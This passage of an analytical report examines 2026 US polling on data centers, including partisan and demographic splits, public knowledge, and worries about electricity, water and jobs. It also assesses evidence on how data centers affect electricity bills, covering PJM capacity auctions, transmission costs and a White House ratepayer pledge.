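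However, Politico's January starting point looks unusual. Support for a nearby data center was then only 9 points higher among Trump voters than among Harris voters, but Change Research had already found a 23-point party gap in local support in December. Part of the polarization that Politico reported may therefore have existed before its January poll.

Trump voters' support for data centers fell from 45% to 34%, BTW Media reported, and their net support fell from +19 to +1. Opposition figures alone don't show all of this shift, because many of these voters seem to have stopped supporting data centers without yet opposing them.

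Over a longer period, Democrats probably did move further. In Virginia, the share of Democrats comfortable with a local data center fell by 44 points after 2023, to 28%, compared with a 34-point fall among all voters. Trump's association with the industry may have contributed. In January, 49% of Harris voters backed building more data centers in the United States, but only 28% backed a push by Trump to build data centers to develop AI models. The second question added both Trump and AI, so the comparison doesn't separate their effects.

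### Age, sex, education and place

Adults under 30 were the most opposed age group in both Annenberg surveys, but opposition grew more among those 65 and over. Between the spring and summer surveys, it rose from 58% to 70% among the younger group and from 41% to 57% among the older group, whose support fell from 33% to 17%. The 13-point age gap in the summer survey is only just larger than chance would usually produce in groups of this size, but the spring survey also found younger adults more opposed.

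By contrast, a June poll for Climate Power, a climate advocacy group, found that young men were favorable toward data centers and seniors were negative (Global Strategy Group, *Voters hesitant on data centers in their community generally*, 2026). Annenberg's under-30 group included women, but that does not explain the difference. Even if half the group were men and every woman in it was opposed, about 40% of the men would still have been opposed and only 16% in support. Annenberg is the better guide to how opinion varies by age because it recruited respondents at random and found the same pattern more than once.

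Women viewed data centers more negatively than men did. When The Economist/YouGov asked in late spring whether new data centers were good or bad for the country, the net rating was −37 among women and −14 among men, according to The Common Sense's *Americans Divided On New Data Centers* (2026). In Politico's January poll, 58% of men and 41% of women supported building more data centers nationally. But no age, sex, race or ideological group in the Economist/YouGov poll supported building one in its own community, according to RealClearPolling's *Plurality of Americans Want Data Center Construction Halted*.

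The widest demographic gap was by education. In Emerson's July poll, 79% of people with postgraduate degrees, 72% of college graduates and 37% of people with a high school degree were opposed. Since December, opposition had risen by 27 points among postgraduates and by 9 among people with a high school degree. A poll that reached too many graduates and did not correct for it would overstate opposition considerably.

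Evidence on whether opposition differs by where people live is weaker. Isabel Miller (2026) reported in *Survey* that the University of Illinois and Purdue University surveyed about 1,000 people and found rural residents more worried than others about electricity costs and farmland. People with these worries may not oppose data centers, however.

It is unclear whether living near a data center makes people like it. In Politico's January poll, 53% of people within a mile of one would support another nearby, compared with 31% of people at least 20 miles away. But Pew found that living near one had little effect on people's views. People who live nearby are also more likely to live in cities, so they may differ from others in ways unrelated to data centers. Virginia's voters have lived with the industry longer than almost anyone, and their views suggest that familiarity doesn't necessarily bring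 acceptance.

### How much people know

At the end of 2025 most Americans had heard little or nothing about data centers, according to a poll by Navigator Research, a Democratic-aligned firm (Aton, 2025, *Most Americans know little about data centers, poll finds*). Respondents split almost evenly on having a data center in their community, with 36% in support, 32% opposed and 32% unsure. In January the Pew Research Center (2026) found that 25% of adults had heard a lot about data centers, 50% a little and 25% nothing at all.

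Some people had heard of data centers but did not know what they were. In Politico's January poll, roughly a quarter of people either said they didn't know a data center's main function or got it wrong. Some thought it was a factory for phones and computers, or a place where the public could play virtual reality games. Only 21% were very confident in their answers to the poll's questions about data centers.

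CBS News' *More oppose than favor data centers in their area* (2026) reports that in early June most Americans still did not think they knew a lot about data centers, even though opponents of a local one outnumbered supporters by more than two to one. The less people felt they knew, the less likely they were to favor a data center in their area. YouGov polled 2,023 people on June 2–4, with a margin of error of 2.8 points, according to Rich Miller's *CBS poll* (2026).

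Industry advertisers might not win people over by informing them. In January the Pew Research Center found that people who had heard more about data centers were more negative about them. Among those who had heard a lot, 67% thought data centers were mostly bad for home energy costs, compared with 42% of those who had heard a little.

The two findings are compatible. People who know little often answer "not sure," which lowers both the share in favor and the share who are negative. As they learn more, some could become supporters and others opponents. Neither survey followed people as they learned, so neither can show how new information would change their views. Residents who have heard a lot may also have heard it mostly from opponents.

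People also know little about data centers in their own neighborhoods. A June survey of 6,872 registered voters by Milltown Partners found that 8% knew of one near their home. Fortune reported this under a misleading headline, "Only 8% of opponents actually live near one." The article describes the 8% first as a share of opponents and then as a share of all Americans, and it says 23% of Americans thought there might be a data center near their home. On either reading of the 8%, most opponents cannot have turned against data centers because of direct experience with one nearby.

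People who use AI oppose data centers almost as much as people who don't. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found 64% opposition among people who had not used AI in the past month and 60% among both light and heavy users. How much people used AI in the spring did not predict whether they opposed a data center in the summer. Heavy users did have a better opinion of AI itself, with 29% expecting it to have a negative effect on the country, compared with 54% of nonusers. The industry therefore can't assume that people who come to like AI will accept data centers.

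### Unformed opinion or settled dislike

People know little about data centers and opinion has changed quickly, so their views may not be firm and could change again. Global Strategy Group called voters' views "deeply fluid" in its June memo for Climate Power. In its poll, 44% opposed a data center in their community, 35% supported one and 22% were not sure. Climate Power wants data centers to run on wind and solar power, so it had a reason to emphasize that voters were open to persuasion.

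A poll by RMG Research in early May offers some support for that reading. The firm told 1,000 registered voters that data centers power the high-speed internet behind remote work, telehealth, streaming and smartphones, without mentioning AI, electricity or water. It then asked about building one in their community. The Napolitan News Service (2026) reported that 49% were in favor and 40% were opposed, in the same month that Heatmap found 70% opposition. A favorable introduction may change what people tell a pollster, but this poll does not show that they would hold the same view after hearing from the other side.

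Annenberg's repeated interviews measure more directly how firm opinions are. The correlation between people's spring and summer answers on local data centers was 0.55, where 1 would mean that everyone kept the same position relative to everyone else and 0 would mean that the first answer didn't help predict the second. Views of data centers were somewhat less stable than views of AI's effect on the country, for which the correlation was 0.64. An equal shift by everyone would leave the correlation at 1, so people's answers must have moved by different amounts. Some of that is inconsistent answering, since even the question about how often people used AI had a correlation of only 0.66.

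Unformed opinion should drift in both directions, but every polling series moved toward opposition. In Annenberg's polling, the growth was in strong opposition, and Emerson's neutral group shrank by more than half. The best-educated voters were also the most opposed, which is hard to explain if opposition comes mainly from ignorance. Support seems weaker than opposition. Christopher Borick, a political scientist at Muhlenberg College, concluded this in February from how quickly Politico's respondents stopped supporting a data center when the poll attached a cost to it.

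The most likely explanation is that most people had no firm opinion in 2025 and many had formed a negative one by the summer of 2026. Opinions only a few months old could still change, and Kennedy found in September that many people remained unsure about data centers or unfamiliar with them. How much an advertising campaign could gain from those people depends on how many there are, and pollsters disagree. In Politico's July poll, supporters and people who took neither side made up 59%, so a campaign could in principle win a majority without converting any opponents. In Annenberg's poll they made up 39%, so the industry would be 11 points short of half even if it won over every neutral respondent.

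## What people told pollsters about electricity costs, water and jobs

By August 2026, half of Americans thought data centers were mostly bad for home energy costs, and fewer than a quarter thought they were mostly good for local jobs, according to the Pew Research Center. Together, the three surveys that asked most about people's reasons, from Pew, AP-NORC and Gallup, show fairly well which worries are common. Which of those worries turn people against a data center is less clear, since someone can worry about an effect without opposing a data center because of it.

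### The three surveys

Pew surveyed 10,548 adults from July 20 to August 9 and published the results on September 22. *More Americans now say data centers are negative for the environment* (Kennedy, 2026) compares their answers with those of 8,512 adults in January. Both times, Pew asked whether data centers were mostly good or mostly bad for five things, including home energy costs and local jobs but not water. People could also answer "neither" or say they were not sure.

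AP-NORC surveyed 3,424 adults in July with the Energy Policy Institute at the University of Chicago (EPIC) and published the results on September 16. Pollsters asked how concerned people were about data centers' effects on nearby electricity prices, water supplies and power outages, how much benefit they expected, and which policies they supported.

In May, Gallup published its March telephone poll and an April web survey that asked people for their reasons in their own words. News reports were still citing both in September. The April survey sampled 2,054 members of Gallup's panel, according to AI Nexus Daily's *Americans do not want AI data centers in their backyards* (2026). It took place about three months before the other two surveys, and opposition grew in between, so the mix of reasons may have changed too.

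Gallup's March poll also asked, in parallel wording, about a nuclear power plant, which is among the least welcome neighbors pollsters usually ask about. Fifty-three percent opposed one in their area, 18 points fewer than opposed a data center. Opposition to a nuclear plant has never exceeded 63% since Gallup began asking in 2001. Gallup asked about each project separately, so the results don't quite show that Americans would rather live near a nuclear plant than a data center, as AI Nexus Daily concluded. The data center question also mentioned AI, so some of the gap may be dislike of AI.

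Gallup's March poll found that total opposition hardly differed by age, education or income. It varied more by region, at 76% in the Midwest, 75% in the South, 68% in the East and 63% in the West. Emerson's July poll, however, found a wide gap by education.

### Electricity

In Pew's surveys, the share of adults who called data centers mostly bad for home energy costs rose from 38% in January to 50% in August. Only 4% called them mostly good. By the standard formula, the margin of error for a change between two samples of this size is about 1.4 points before accounting for weighting, so chance cannot explain this rise or the others in Pew's table.

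| Data centers are mostly bad for | January | August | Rise in points | August figure if only awareness had changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The environment | 39% | 54% | 15 | 47% |
| Home energy costs | 38% | 50% | 12 | 46% |
| People's quality of life nearby | 30% | 49% | 19 | 36% |
| Local jobs | 15% | 24% | 9 | 18% |
| Local tax revenue | 12% | 21% | 9 | 15% |

The last column, calculated from Pew's figures, is included because a rise in this table doesn't necessarily mean that anyone changed their mind. In January, Pew Research Center (2026) asked these questions only of people who had heard at least a little about data centers, then reported the answers as shares of all adults, so people who had heard nothing could not count as negative. *Americans' views on data centers have turned more negative* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that by August the share who had heard nothing had dropped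 from 25% to 12%, and the share who had heard a lot had risen from 25% to 35%. That leaves about 53% who had heard a little.

In January, 67% of those who had heard a lot and 42% of those who had heard a little thought data centers were mostly bad for home energy costs. Suppose people at each level of awareness had gone on thinking the same. The August figure would then have been

0.35 × 67% + 0.53 × 42% ≈ 46%

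By this calculation, greater awareness accounts for about 8 of the 12 points, and only the other 4 reflect harsher views among people who had heard the same amount about data centers. This assumes that Pew filtered the questions the same way in August, and that people who had recently heard of data centers reacted like those who already had. Neither is certain, but the difference between the rows is large. Negative views of the effect on quality of life rose 13 points more than awareness would predict, about three times the excess for energy costs. Complaints about bills spread mostly because more people had heard of data centers, while something else made people think worse of living near one.

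AP-NORC asked a more demanding question, and a majority were still "extremely" or "very" concerned about data centers' effect on electricity prices in host communities (Ramakrishnan and Sanders, 2026, *Americans are increasingly concerned about the environmental impact of AI*). Most adults were also at least somewhat concerned about power outages.

Many Americans already believed that data centers raise electricity bills before most of the year's arguments about them. In a November 2025 YouGov poll of 1,000 Americans, 66% said a large data center in their area would raise electricity prices, and 8% said it would lower them. *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026), from the Salata Institute, a climate research institute at Harvard University, reports these figures. Pew's figure of 38% two months later is not directly comparable, because Pew offered a "not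 sure" option, which 21% chose, and recorded no answer from the quarter of adults who had never heard of data centers.

Democrats and Republicans differ less over data centers' effect on electricity costs than over their effect on the environment. In a January Pew survey, 44% of Democrats and 33% of Republicans said data centers were mostly bad for home energy costs, a gap of 11 points, compared with 19 points on the environment. The 11-point gap came largely from liberal Democrats. *How Americans view data centers' impact in key areas* (Gramlich, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) reports that 57% of them took the negative view of energy costs, compared with 35% of moderate and conservative Democrats. When another Pew question asked about the causes of rising power bills, 43% of respondents called data centers a major reason, with similar figures in both parties, according to Techyes' *43 percent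 of Americans blame data centers*.

### Water

AP-NORC is the best of the three sources on water because it asked every respondent directly about water. A majority were extremely or very concerned about data centers' effect on local water supplies. Gedeon Kebede, a student from Cincinnati, told Ramakrishnan and Sanders that data centers were taking water from "agriculture and farmers and places that really need it." Mary Fisher, a retired Republican in Jacksonville, Florida, had seen no data centers go up in her neighborhood and had not considered them a worry.

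The survey's main results on AI and data centers were:

| AP-NORC/EPIC, July 2026 | All adults |
|---|---|
| Extremely or very concerned about AI's environmental impact | 53% (41% in 2025) |
| Think AI will hurt the environment more than help it | 47% (33% in 2025) |
| Extremely or very concerned about data centers' effect on local electricity prices | A majority |
| Extremely or very concerned about their effect on local water supplies | A majority |
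| Call data centers extremely or very beneficial for technological advancement | About a quarter |
| Call them extremely or very beneficial for job creation | About 2 in 10 |
| Call them not very or not at all beneficial for job creation | About a third |
| Would require them to use clean energy | About two-thirds |
| Would limit the number of new ones | About 6 in 10 |
| Would require them to pay for grid upgrades | Most |

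The 53% in the first row got the most news coverage, but it measures concern about the environmental effects of AI in general, not about water or a particular data center. It does suggest that AI has an unusual reputation, since only about 3 in 10 were as concerned about the environmental effects of meat production or air travel.

Labow reports that worry about AI's environmental impact grew fastest among adults under 30, from 38% in 2025 to 60% in 2026. In 2025, they had been no more worried than older adults. About two-thirds of Democrats and about 4 in 10 Republicans were highly concerned in 2026. The share of Democrats had been about half in 2025.

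In Gallup's April survey, 18% of opponents mentioned water without prompting. Another 16% mentioned pollution, a category that included noise as well as dirty air and water.

Pew asked about the environment in general rather than water specifically. In August, that question drew more negative answers than the other four. Half of rural residents thought data centers were mostly bad for the environment, up from 32% in January, Pogorelec reports. Developers plan to put most new data centers in rural areas. Rural residents may have been thinking of wells and farmland, but they could equally have meant noise or the loss of open land, and Pew's question doesn't distinguish between these concerns.

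### Jobs

The public grew more doubtful during 2026 that data centers help local employment, a benefit supporters often cite. In January, 25% of people told Pew that data centers were mostly good for local jobs, and 15% said they were mostly bad. By August the negative share had risen to 24%, about the same as the positive share. Views of local tax revenue shifted similarly, from 23% good and 12% bad to an even split.

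The share of people who viewed data centers' effect on jobs positively was still between 21% and 24% in August, so it can have fallen by only a few points since January. Most of the net increase in critics must therefore have come from people who in January had been neutral, unsure or unaware of data centers. More people had formed an opinion about jobs, but the positive share had not grown.

In an AP-NORC poll, about 2 in 10 respondents said data centers were extremely or very beneficial for job creation, and half said they were at least somewhat beneficial. A third saw little or no benefit. Republicans were more positive than Democrats, but about 3 in 10 Republicans also saw little or no benefit.

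In the November 2025 YouGov survey, nearly two-thirds said a local data center would create long-term jobs, and fewer than 10% thought it would reduce them. Opinion may have soured by July, but AP-NORC also asked a different question. Someone who expects a data center to hire 50 people, but doesn't consider 50 jobs a great benefit to a county, would be counted as positive about jobs in the YouGov survey but not in AP-NORC's. One AP-NORC respondent, Eriech Tapia of Arlington, Virginia, praised the temporary construction workers that projects bring in, a real benefit but a different one from permanent employment.

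Some of the quarter of adults who told Pew that data centers are bad for local jobs were probably thinking of AI. Data centers do not usually put local people out of work, but the AI systems they run might. In Politico's January poll, electricity was the leading concern in most age groups, but among people aged 18 to 24, 30% cited job losses as a top concern, more than cited electricity prices or reliability, Plautz and Marshall report. Pew's phrase "local jobs" could refer either to hiring at data centers or to jobs lost to AI, and an advertisement about construction hiring would address only the first.

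In Gallup's April survey, 55% of people who favored a local data center gave job opportunities as a reason. Only 13% named tax revenue, and few mentioned AI's benefits to technology or to themselves.

### Why open and closed questions give different pictures

Only 18% of data center opponents in Gallup's poll mentioned water, but a majority of all adults told AP-NORC they were highly concerned about it. The results for energy use follow the same pattern. Both polls can be right because Gallup counted how many opponents mentioned each issue, while AP-NORC asked all adults how concerned they were about it.

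Gallup asked an open question, so people had to supply their own reasons. Answers to such questions reflect what is on people's minds at the time. Many respondents type only one reason, so a person who writes that data centers use too much power may be just as worried about water.

Gallup's staff then had to sort the answers into categories, and narrower categories produce smaller numbers. Half of opponents complained about the use of resources, with 18% mentioning water and 18% mentioning energy. At least 14% must have named some other resource or complained about resources in general, and some of those people surely had water in mind. Gallup also counted higher utility bills as an economic complaint, separate from energy use. Pluribus News, a site that covers state politics, puts that figure at 15%, so between 18% and 33% of opponents mentioned energy use or utility bills, depending on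 how many mentioned both. The tie between water and energy may therefore be an accident of how Gallup drew its categories.

A closed question names a worry and asks people to rate it. This captures concerns that people would not have thought to write down, but it also makes concern very easy to express, since people don't have to choose between worries. A July poll by Morning Consult for ARI, an advocacy group, shows the result. It asked 2,202 registered voters about several possible effects of data centers. Seventy-seven percent were concerned about electricity bills, according to ARI's *Data Center National Polling* (2026), and the same share were concerned about deals negotiated without public input. For water, the full results from ARI (2026) add up to 74%.

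The shares of people who were very concerned are almost as close together as the totals, at 53% for bills, 50% for secrecy and 49% for water. This is weak evidence that voters care as much about how deals are negotiated as about their bills. The poll stated each effect as a fact, such as "Data centers increase electricity bills for families and small businesses," and the item on secret deals added that voters "deserve a say." Few people will answer that such statements don't concern them.

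Gallup's percentages also have a smaller base than AP-NORC's, which is easy to miss when a news story puts them side by side. Gallup reported the reasons of opponents and supporters separately. If its April respondents divided as its March respondents had, with 71% opposed and 27% in favor, then:

- 18% of opponents is about 13% of all adults who volunteered water as a reason to oppose a data center.
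- 55% of supporters is about 15% of all adults who volunteered jobs as a reason to favor one.

About as many people mentioned jobs to Gallup unprompted as mentioned water, although Gallup's figures make jobs look three times as prominent. When AP-NORC asked about each issue by name, more than half of adults were highly concerned about the water supply, while about 2 in 10 saw a large benefit in job creation. That is not many more than the 15% who had mentioned jobs unprompted, and the difference would be even smaller if Gallup had asked opponents what good a data center might do, because the 15% is probably too low. Many people who don't bring up water themselves seem to worry about it once somebody mentions it, but few seem to become enthusiastic about jobs in the same way.

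### Which worry matters most

When pollsters ask people to choose between concerns about data centers, electricity costs usually come first. America Is All In (2026), a climate advocacy group, had people pick their top three concerns from a list, and 38% included higher utility costs while 27% included the strain on local water. Asked to pick benefits in the same way, people chose local, well-paid jobs most often, at 39%. The group's figures on local opposition are identical to those in Global Strategy Group's poll for Climate Power, so this is probably the same survey. Climate Power's *NEW POLLING* (2026) reports an earlier poll, from January and February, in which respondents compared worries in pairs and picked utility costs as the greater worry 64% of the time. Politico's poll also found more concern about electricity than about noise or environmental damage.

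Higher bills are probably the most widespread specific worry. Both advocacy groups wrote their own lists of worries and want data centers to run on clean power, but Politico, which has no such interest, got a similar ranking.

Concerns about electricity prices aren't necessarily the main cause of opposition, because a worry that supporters and opponents share can't explain why they disagree. Stephen Ansolabehere, the Harvard political scientist who designed the November 2025 survey, looked for the beliefs that best separated supporters from opponents. People who thought a data center would lower electricity prices were 36 percentage points more likely to support one than people who thought it would raise them. But people who expect higher bills also tend to expect more pollution and a lower quality of life. When Ansolabehere accounted for those beliefs, along with views on jobs and growth,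 the link between expected prices and support shrank by about half. Expected quality of life was nearly three times as important as any other factor, the Salata Institute reports.

"Quality of life" is close to a summary of everything else on the list, so some of its apparent importance must come from people who dislike data centers for other reasons and are likely to say that one would make the community worse. The survey was also small, and it took place when opinion was still evenly balanced. Ansolabehere scored support from 0 to 1, and data centers scored 0.51, behind warehouses at 0.61 and car factories at 0.57 but well ahead of petrochemical plants at 0.37. The institute concluded that data centers were not uniquely controversial, but that is hard to maintain for 2026 because they came last of ten kinds of development in ITIF's August poll.

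In November 2025, two-thirds of Americans already expected a data center to raise electricity prices, yet Americans were on average neutral about having one (0.51). Expecting higher bills was evidently not enough to make most people oppose a data center.

Gallup's March poll also found that opposition to a local data center varied much less with worry about energy than with worry about the environment. Among people worried about the availability and affordability of energy, 73% were opposed, compared with 65% of those who were not worried. For worry about the quality of the environment, the figures were 78% and 52%. Even if energy worries caused the whole 8-point difference, removing them would still have left nearly two-thirds of the public opposed. But Gallup asked about energy in general, and someone who was not worried about the national supply could still be upset about their own bill.

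Pew's trend fits as well, since quality-of-life complaints had the largest rise in its table, and greater awareness explained less of that rise than of any other. The share of Republicans who thought data centers were bad for quality of life nearby rose from 24% to 42%. In the same survey, 60% of all adults said they would be uncomfortable with a new data center in their area, including 54% of Republicans and 68% of Democrats.

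Electricity costs are probably the most common complaint, but a general sense that a data center would spoil the area probably matters more in determining who opposes one. A developer who promised to protect ratepayers would address the most common worry but could still face a hostile majority. All of this evidence comes from comparing people who hold different beliefs, so it cannot show what would happen if someone's beliefs changed. Researchers need survey experiments to test that.

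### What people want done about it

Majorities of both Democrats and Republicans told AP-NORC they would require data centers to pay for upgrading the electric grid. The idea is appealing because it addresses electricity bills without stopping construction. By the summer, politicians of both parties, including Trump, had endorsed some version of it.

In the AP-NORC poll, about two-thirds of adults favored requiring data centers to get their electricity from clean sources such as wind or solar. The parties were more divided on this, with about 8 in 10 Democrats and 56% of Republicans in favor. In Climate Power's winter poll, voters supported data centers running on clean energy by 25 points and opposed those running on fossil fuels by 16. Climate Power promotes clean energy, but AP-NORC does not, and it still found that most Republicans favored the requirement.

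About 6 in 10 supported limiting the number of new data centers, again including most Democrats and most Republicans. AP-NORC did not specify a limit, so supporters could include both people who want no more data centers and people who would accept a thousand more. Since about 67% favored a clean energy rule, at least roughly 27% must have favored both policies.

These closed questions mention no tradeoffs, and support for restrictions is lower when pollsters ask people to weigh them. In a spring Morning Consult poll, 45% said the country should stop building data centers to reduce electricity demand, and 38% said it should keep building them and increase the supply of electricity, RealClearPolling reports. Republicans and Democrats both leaned toward stopping, Democrats by a wider margin. In the July ARI poll, 24% of voters would have stopped a project outright. An August poll for Issues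 & Insights (2026), an opinion site friendly to data centers, made people choose a single policy, and 24% chose slowing construction.

The gap between 60% and 24% resembles the one between open and closed questions about water. Most people will agree to a limit when someone offers one, but many would not ask for it first. Candidates could therefore call for strict conditions on data centers without losing many voters in either party. In Climate Power's poll, governors were best placed to do so, with 66% of voters trusting their governor to protect their community from a data center's harmful effects, compared with 48% for Democrats in Congress, 44% for the Trump administration and 43% for Republicans in Congress.

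## Measured effects on electricity bills, water supplies and jobs

In the summer polls, people worried about electricity bills and water, and few expected many jobs in return. *Panic! At the Data Center*, an October 2026 opinion article in the Washington Examiner, argues that opposition "mostly rests on misinformation and social panic." Its main evidence is Loudoun County, Virginia, one of the richest counties in the country, which has had data centers for decades without obvious harm to its standard of living, electricity or water. The strength of this argument varies by subject and, for electricity, also by region and year.

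### The forecast of 11.8% of US electricity

The *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) estimates that data centers will use 11.8% of US electricity in 2030, up from 4.7% in 2024. That is 649 terawatt-hours, with a range of 521 to 843, or 9.5% to 15.3% of the national total. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a federal research center in California, took the number of servers and AI chips that analysts expect manufacturers to ship and multiplied it by the power each one draws. They then added the electricity used by cooling and other equipment.

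Much of that range comes from uncertainty about how heavily companies use their AI chips. If the servers that answer users' requests ran at 30% of their capacity in 2030 instead of 20%, and AI servers drew more power while idle, the total would be about a fifth higher. The estimate also assumes that all the custom AI chips in the sales data go to the United States, because nobody publishes how many go abroad.

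Under this forecast, data centers account for a third of the growth in US electricity use between 2024 and 2030. The effect on household bills depends on whether data centers pay at least as much as they add to the cost of the electricity system.

### How a new customer can lower everyone's bill

Much of a utility's spending goes to power plants, lines and substations that cost about the same however much electricity flows through them. Suppose a utility spends $600 million a year on these and sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours, so the cost is 6 cents per kilowatt-hour. A new data center then buys another 2 billion kilowatt-hours a year. If the utility spends an extra $60 million a year to serve it, the cost per kilowatt-hour falls to 5.5 cents ($660 million divided by 12 billion). If the utility spends an extra $180 million, the cost rises to 6.5 cents, and households pay more unless regulators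 set a higher rate for the data center.

Until 2024, data center growth seems to have usually lowered electricity rates. *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (Watten, Bistline and Blanford, 2026) estimated that every 10% increase in a state's data center capacity lowered average residential rates by about 0.4%. It also estimated that data center growth between 2019 and 2024 left the average customer's rates about 6% lower than they would otherwise have been. Two of the paper's three authors work at the Electric Power Research Institute, which utilities largely fund.

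Data center developers look for cheap power, so a simple comparison of states could make data centers appear to cause low prices that were already there. The study avoided this problem by using a federal highway plan from 1947. Fiber-optic cables mostly run along interstate highways, and data centers need fast connections, so states with more miles in the plan attracted more data centers for a reason unrelated to electricity prices.

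The method fails if highway mileage is correlated with something else that held prices down, such as cheap wind power in large states. The results were similar after accounting for the kinds of power plant each state built. The statistical link between highways and data centers is rather weak, but a test designed for weak links still ruled out a price increase.

Other research on those years mostly agrees. *Data centers make easy targets for rising energy bills*, from the conservative think tank AEI, cites a Berkeley Lab paper that found lower retail prices where demand had grown between 2019 and 2024. That pattern did not hold in the mid-Atlantic region, according to *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026), a report from the consultancy E3. The E3 report also describes a Georgia Tech working paper that found a small average rise in local rates after the first data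 center opened in some counties. That rise need not contradict EPRI's result, because a state's average can fall while one utility's customers pay more.

Data centers have also been blamed for electricity price increases that had other causes. California's average rates rose by nearly 40% between 2021 and 2024, largely because of wildfire costs, and the state added few data centers for its size. In Georgia, households using more than 1,000 kilowatt-hours a month were paying about $43 a month more in August 2025 than at the end of 2022. Axios' *Georgia electricity costs rise amid data center boom* (2025) attributes part of that increase to fuel and to two over-budget nuclear reactors.

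### Power lines that all ratepayers pay for

A large data center usually needs its own connection to the high-voltage grid, with new lines and transformers. Many of these connections cost between $25 million and $100 million each, according to *Data centers are already increasing your energy bills* by the Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), which campaigns for clean energy. The group examined utility filings from seven states in the region run by PJM, which operates the grid and power market for 67 million people from New Jersey to Illinois. *New UCS Analysis Reveals Billions of Dollars in Unreported Data Center Costs* (2025) reports 130 projects approved in 2024 whose only purpose was to connect data centers. In more than 95% of them, the utility added the whole cost to the general transmission charges on everybody's bills.

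Transmission connections for data centers in 2024 cost a total of $4.3 billion, including $1.9 billion in Virginia and $1.3 billion in Ohio. Utilities recover such sums over decades, so the amount on any one monthly bill is small. Data centers also pay transmission charges. In Virginia, they use more than a fifth of the electricity and will pay a good part of the $1.9 billion, which reduces the cost to other customers. But the total covers only one year of connections, and charges from other years add to it.

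Sources disagree on whether regulators divide these costs fairly. According to Harvard ELI's *Extracting Profits from the Public* (2025), utilities assure regulators that their deals with technology companies will not affect other customers, but verifying this is "all but impossible" because assigning costs to one customer is so imprecise. The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, replied in Floodlight's *Power for data centers could come at ‘staggering’ cost to consumers* that state commissions have the authority and expertise to keep rates fair. AEI cites a review for Virginia's legislature that found the state's rates "appropriately allocate costs" to the customers responsible for them.

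The Virginia finding and the Union of Concerned Scientists' figures can both be right. The usual rules treat most of the transmission system as shared, so regulators may apply them correctly and still spread the cost of a line that serves one company among customers.

### Capacity auctions

The larger effect in the PJM region comes from its capacity market. PJM pays power plants to be available in a future year, so there is enough electricity when demand is highest. It buys this capacity at auction and pays every plant it selects the same price, set by the most expensive plant it needs.

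A small amount of new demand can therefore raise the price of all capacity. Say a region needs 100 units and the last one costs $30, which sets the price for all of them, so customers pay $3,000. A data center then adds 5 units of demand, and the next plants available cost $60 per unit. All 105 units now cost $60 each. The data center pays $300, and everyone else pays $6,000 instead of $3,000 for the same 100 units.

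The prices in this table come from the State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026). The data center figures come from the *Market Monitor Report* (2026) by Monitoring Analytics, the independent company that monitors PJM's markets.

| Delivery year, starting in June | Price per megawatt-day | Data center demand in PJM's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | Not given |
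| 2025/26 | $269.92 | 7,927 megawatts |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 (price cap) | 11,993 megawatts |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 (price cap) | 17,071 megawatts |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 (price cap) | 21,470 megawatts |

Data centers caused part of the increase. Monitoring Analytics attributes $29.4 billion, or 46%, of the cost of the last four auctions to them. Much of that is for data centers that have not been built yet. In the December 2025 auction, unbuilt data centers accounted for $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion that data centers added, Utility Dive (2026) reported. If some of these never open, customers will have paid for capacity they did not need.

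Monitoring Analytics calculated that data centers' effect on the capacity auctions added $11.11 per megawatt-hour to wholesale costs in the first half of 2026, or 9.7% of the total. That is 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour, so a home using 900 kilowatt-hours a month would pay about $10 more a month if its utility passed on the whole amount. Some households would pay less because utilities that own power plants or have long-term contracts do not pay the auction price for all their capacity (PJM, 2026).

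Total wholesale costs were $38 per megawatt-hour higher than in the same period a year earlier, so data centers' effect on the auctions accounts for at most 29% of the increase. Most of the rest came from the price of energy itself, which in January averaged more than three times its level from March to June. Utility Dive noted that the monitor left out any effect data centers had on energy and transmission prices, so their full share could be larger.

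### Why the studies seem to disagree

EPRI's data end in 2024, before PJM's first high capacity price took effect in June 2025, so EPRI's result is not evidence against the increases that PJM's customers have paid since then.

New customers lower bills when the grid has spare capacity or can add it cheaply, but those conditions have changed. In PJM's July 2026 auction, new and upgraded plants supplied only 525 megawatts, while forecast data center demand was about 4,400 megawatts higher than in the previous auction. PJM fell 6,831 megawatts short of its own reliability standard. In a summary of their work, Watten and colleagues warn that shortages of turbines and transformers could reverse the effect they found, and that construction was relatively modest in the years they studied. Berkeley Lab researcher Ryan Wiser made much the same point in a December 2025 presentation subtitled "It could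 go either way" (Wiser 2025, *Impact of Data Center Load Growth on Retail Electricity Prices*).

Data centers may also raise household electricity bills in Texas. *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (Zhou, Xia and colleagues, 2026) models the effect of completing 371 announced projects there by 2030. Using 2023 weather, it estimates that households would pay 1.64 cents more per kilowatt-hour from May to October, or about $16 a month for a home using 1,000 kilowatt-hours. Higher wholesale prices account for 68% of the increase and transmission charges for 32%. With weather from other recent years, the increase ranges from 1.28 to 2.26 cents.

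Developers probably won't complete all 371 projects, but the increase would not shrink in proportion. The wholesale part of the increase was 1.12 cents with all of the announced demand and still 0.67 cents with only a quarter of it. Letting developers build gas plants next to their data centers helped more, cutting the total increase to 0.92 cents. These projections depend on what the modelers assumed about fuel prices and where companies could build.

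The argument that blaming data centers for higher electricity bills is misinformation was mostly right for the country as a whole up to 2024. It has been wrong since June 2025 in the PJM region, which includes Loudoun County and about a fifth of the US population. The rest of the country has no equally good measurement for 2025 or 2026, so it is unclear whether people there are right to blame data centers for their current bills.

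### The Ratepayer Protection Pledge

The Trump administration's answer to complaints about bills is the Ratepayer Protection Pledge. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed it on March 4, 2026, according to Power Magazine's *Hyperscalers Sign White House Pledge to Fund Data Center Power, Grid Upgrades*. The text, in the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026), has five commitments:

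- Companies will build, bring or buy new power supply for their data centers and pay its full cost.
- They will pay for all the new power lines and grid upgrades their data centers require.
- They will negotiate separate electricity rates and pay for the power set aside for them even if they don't use it.
- They will hire locally and set up training programs.
- They will help to keep the grid reliable, for example by sharing their backup generators during shortages "whenever possible."

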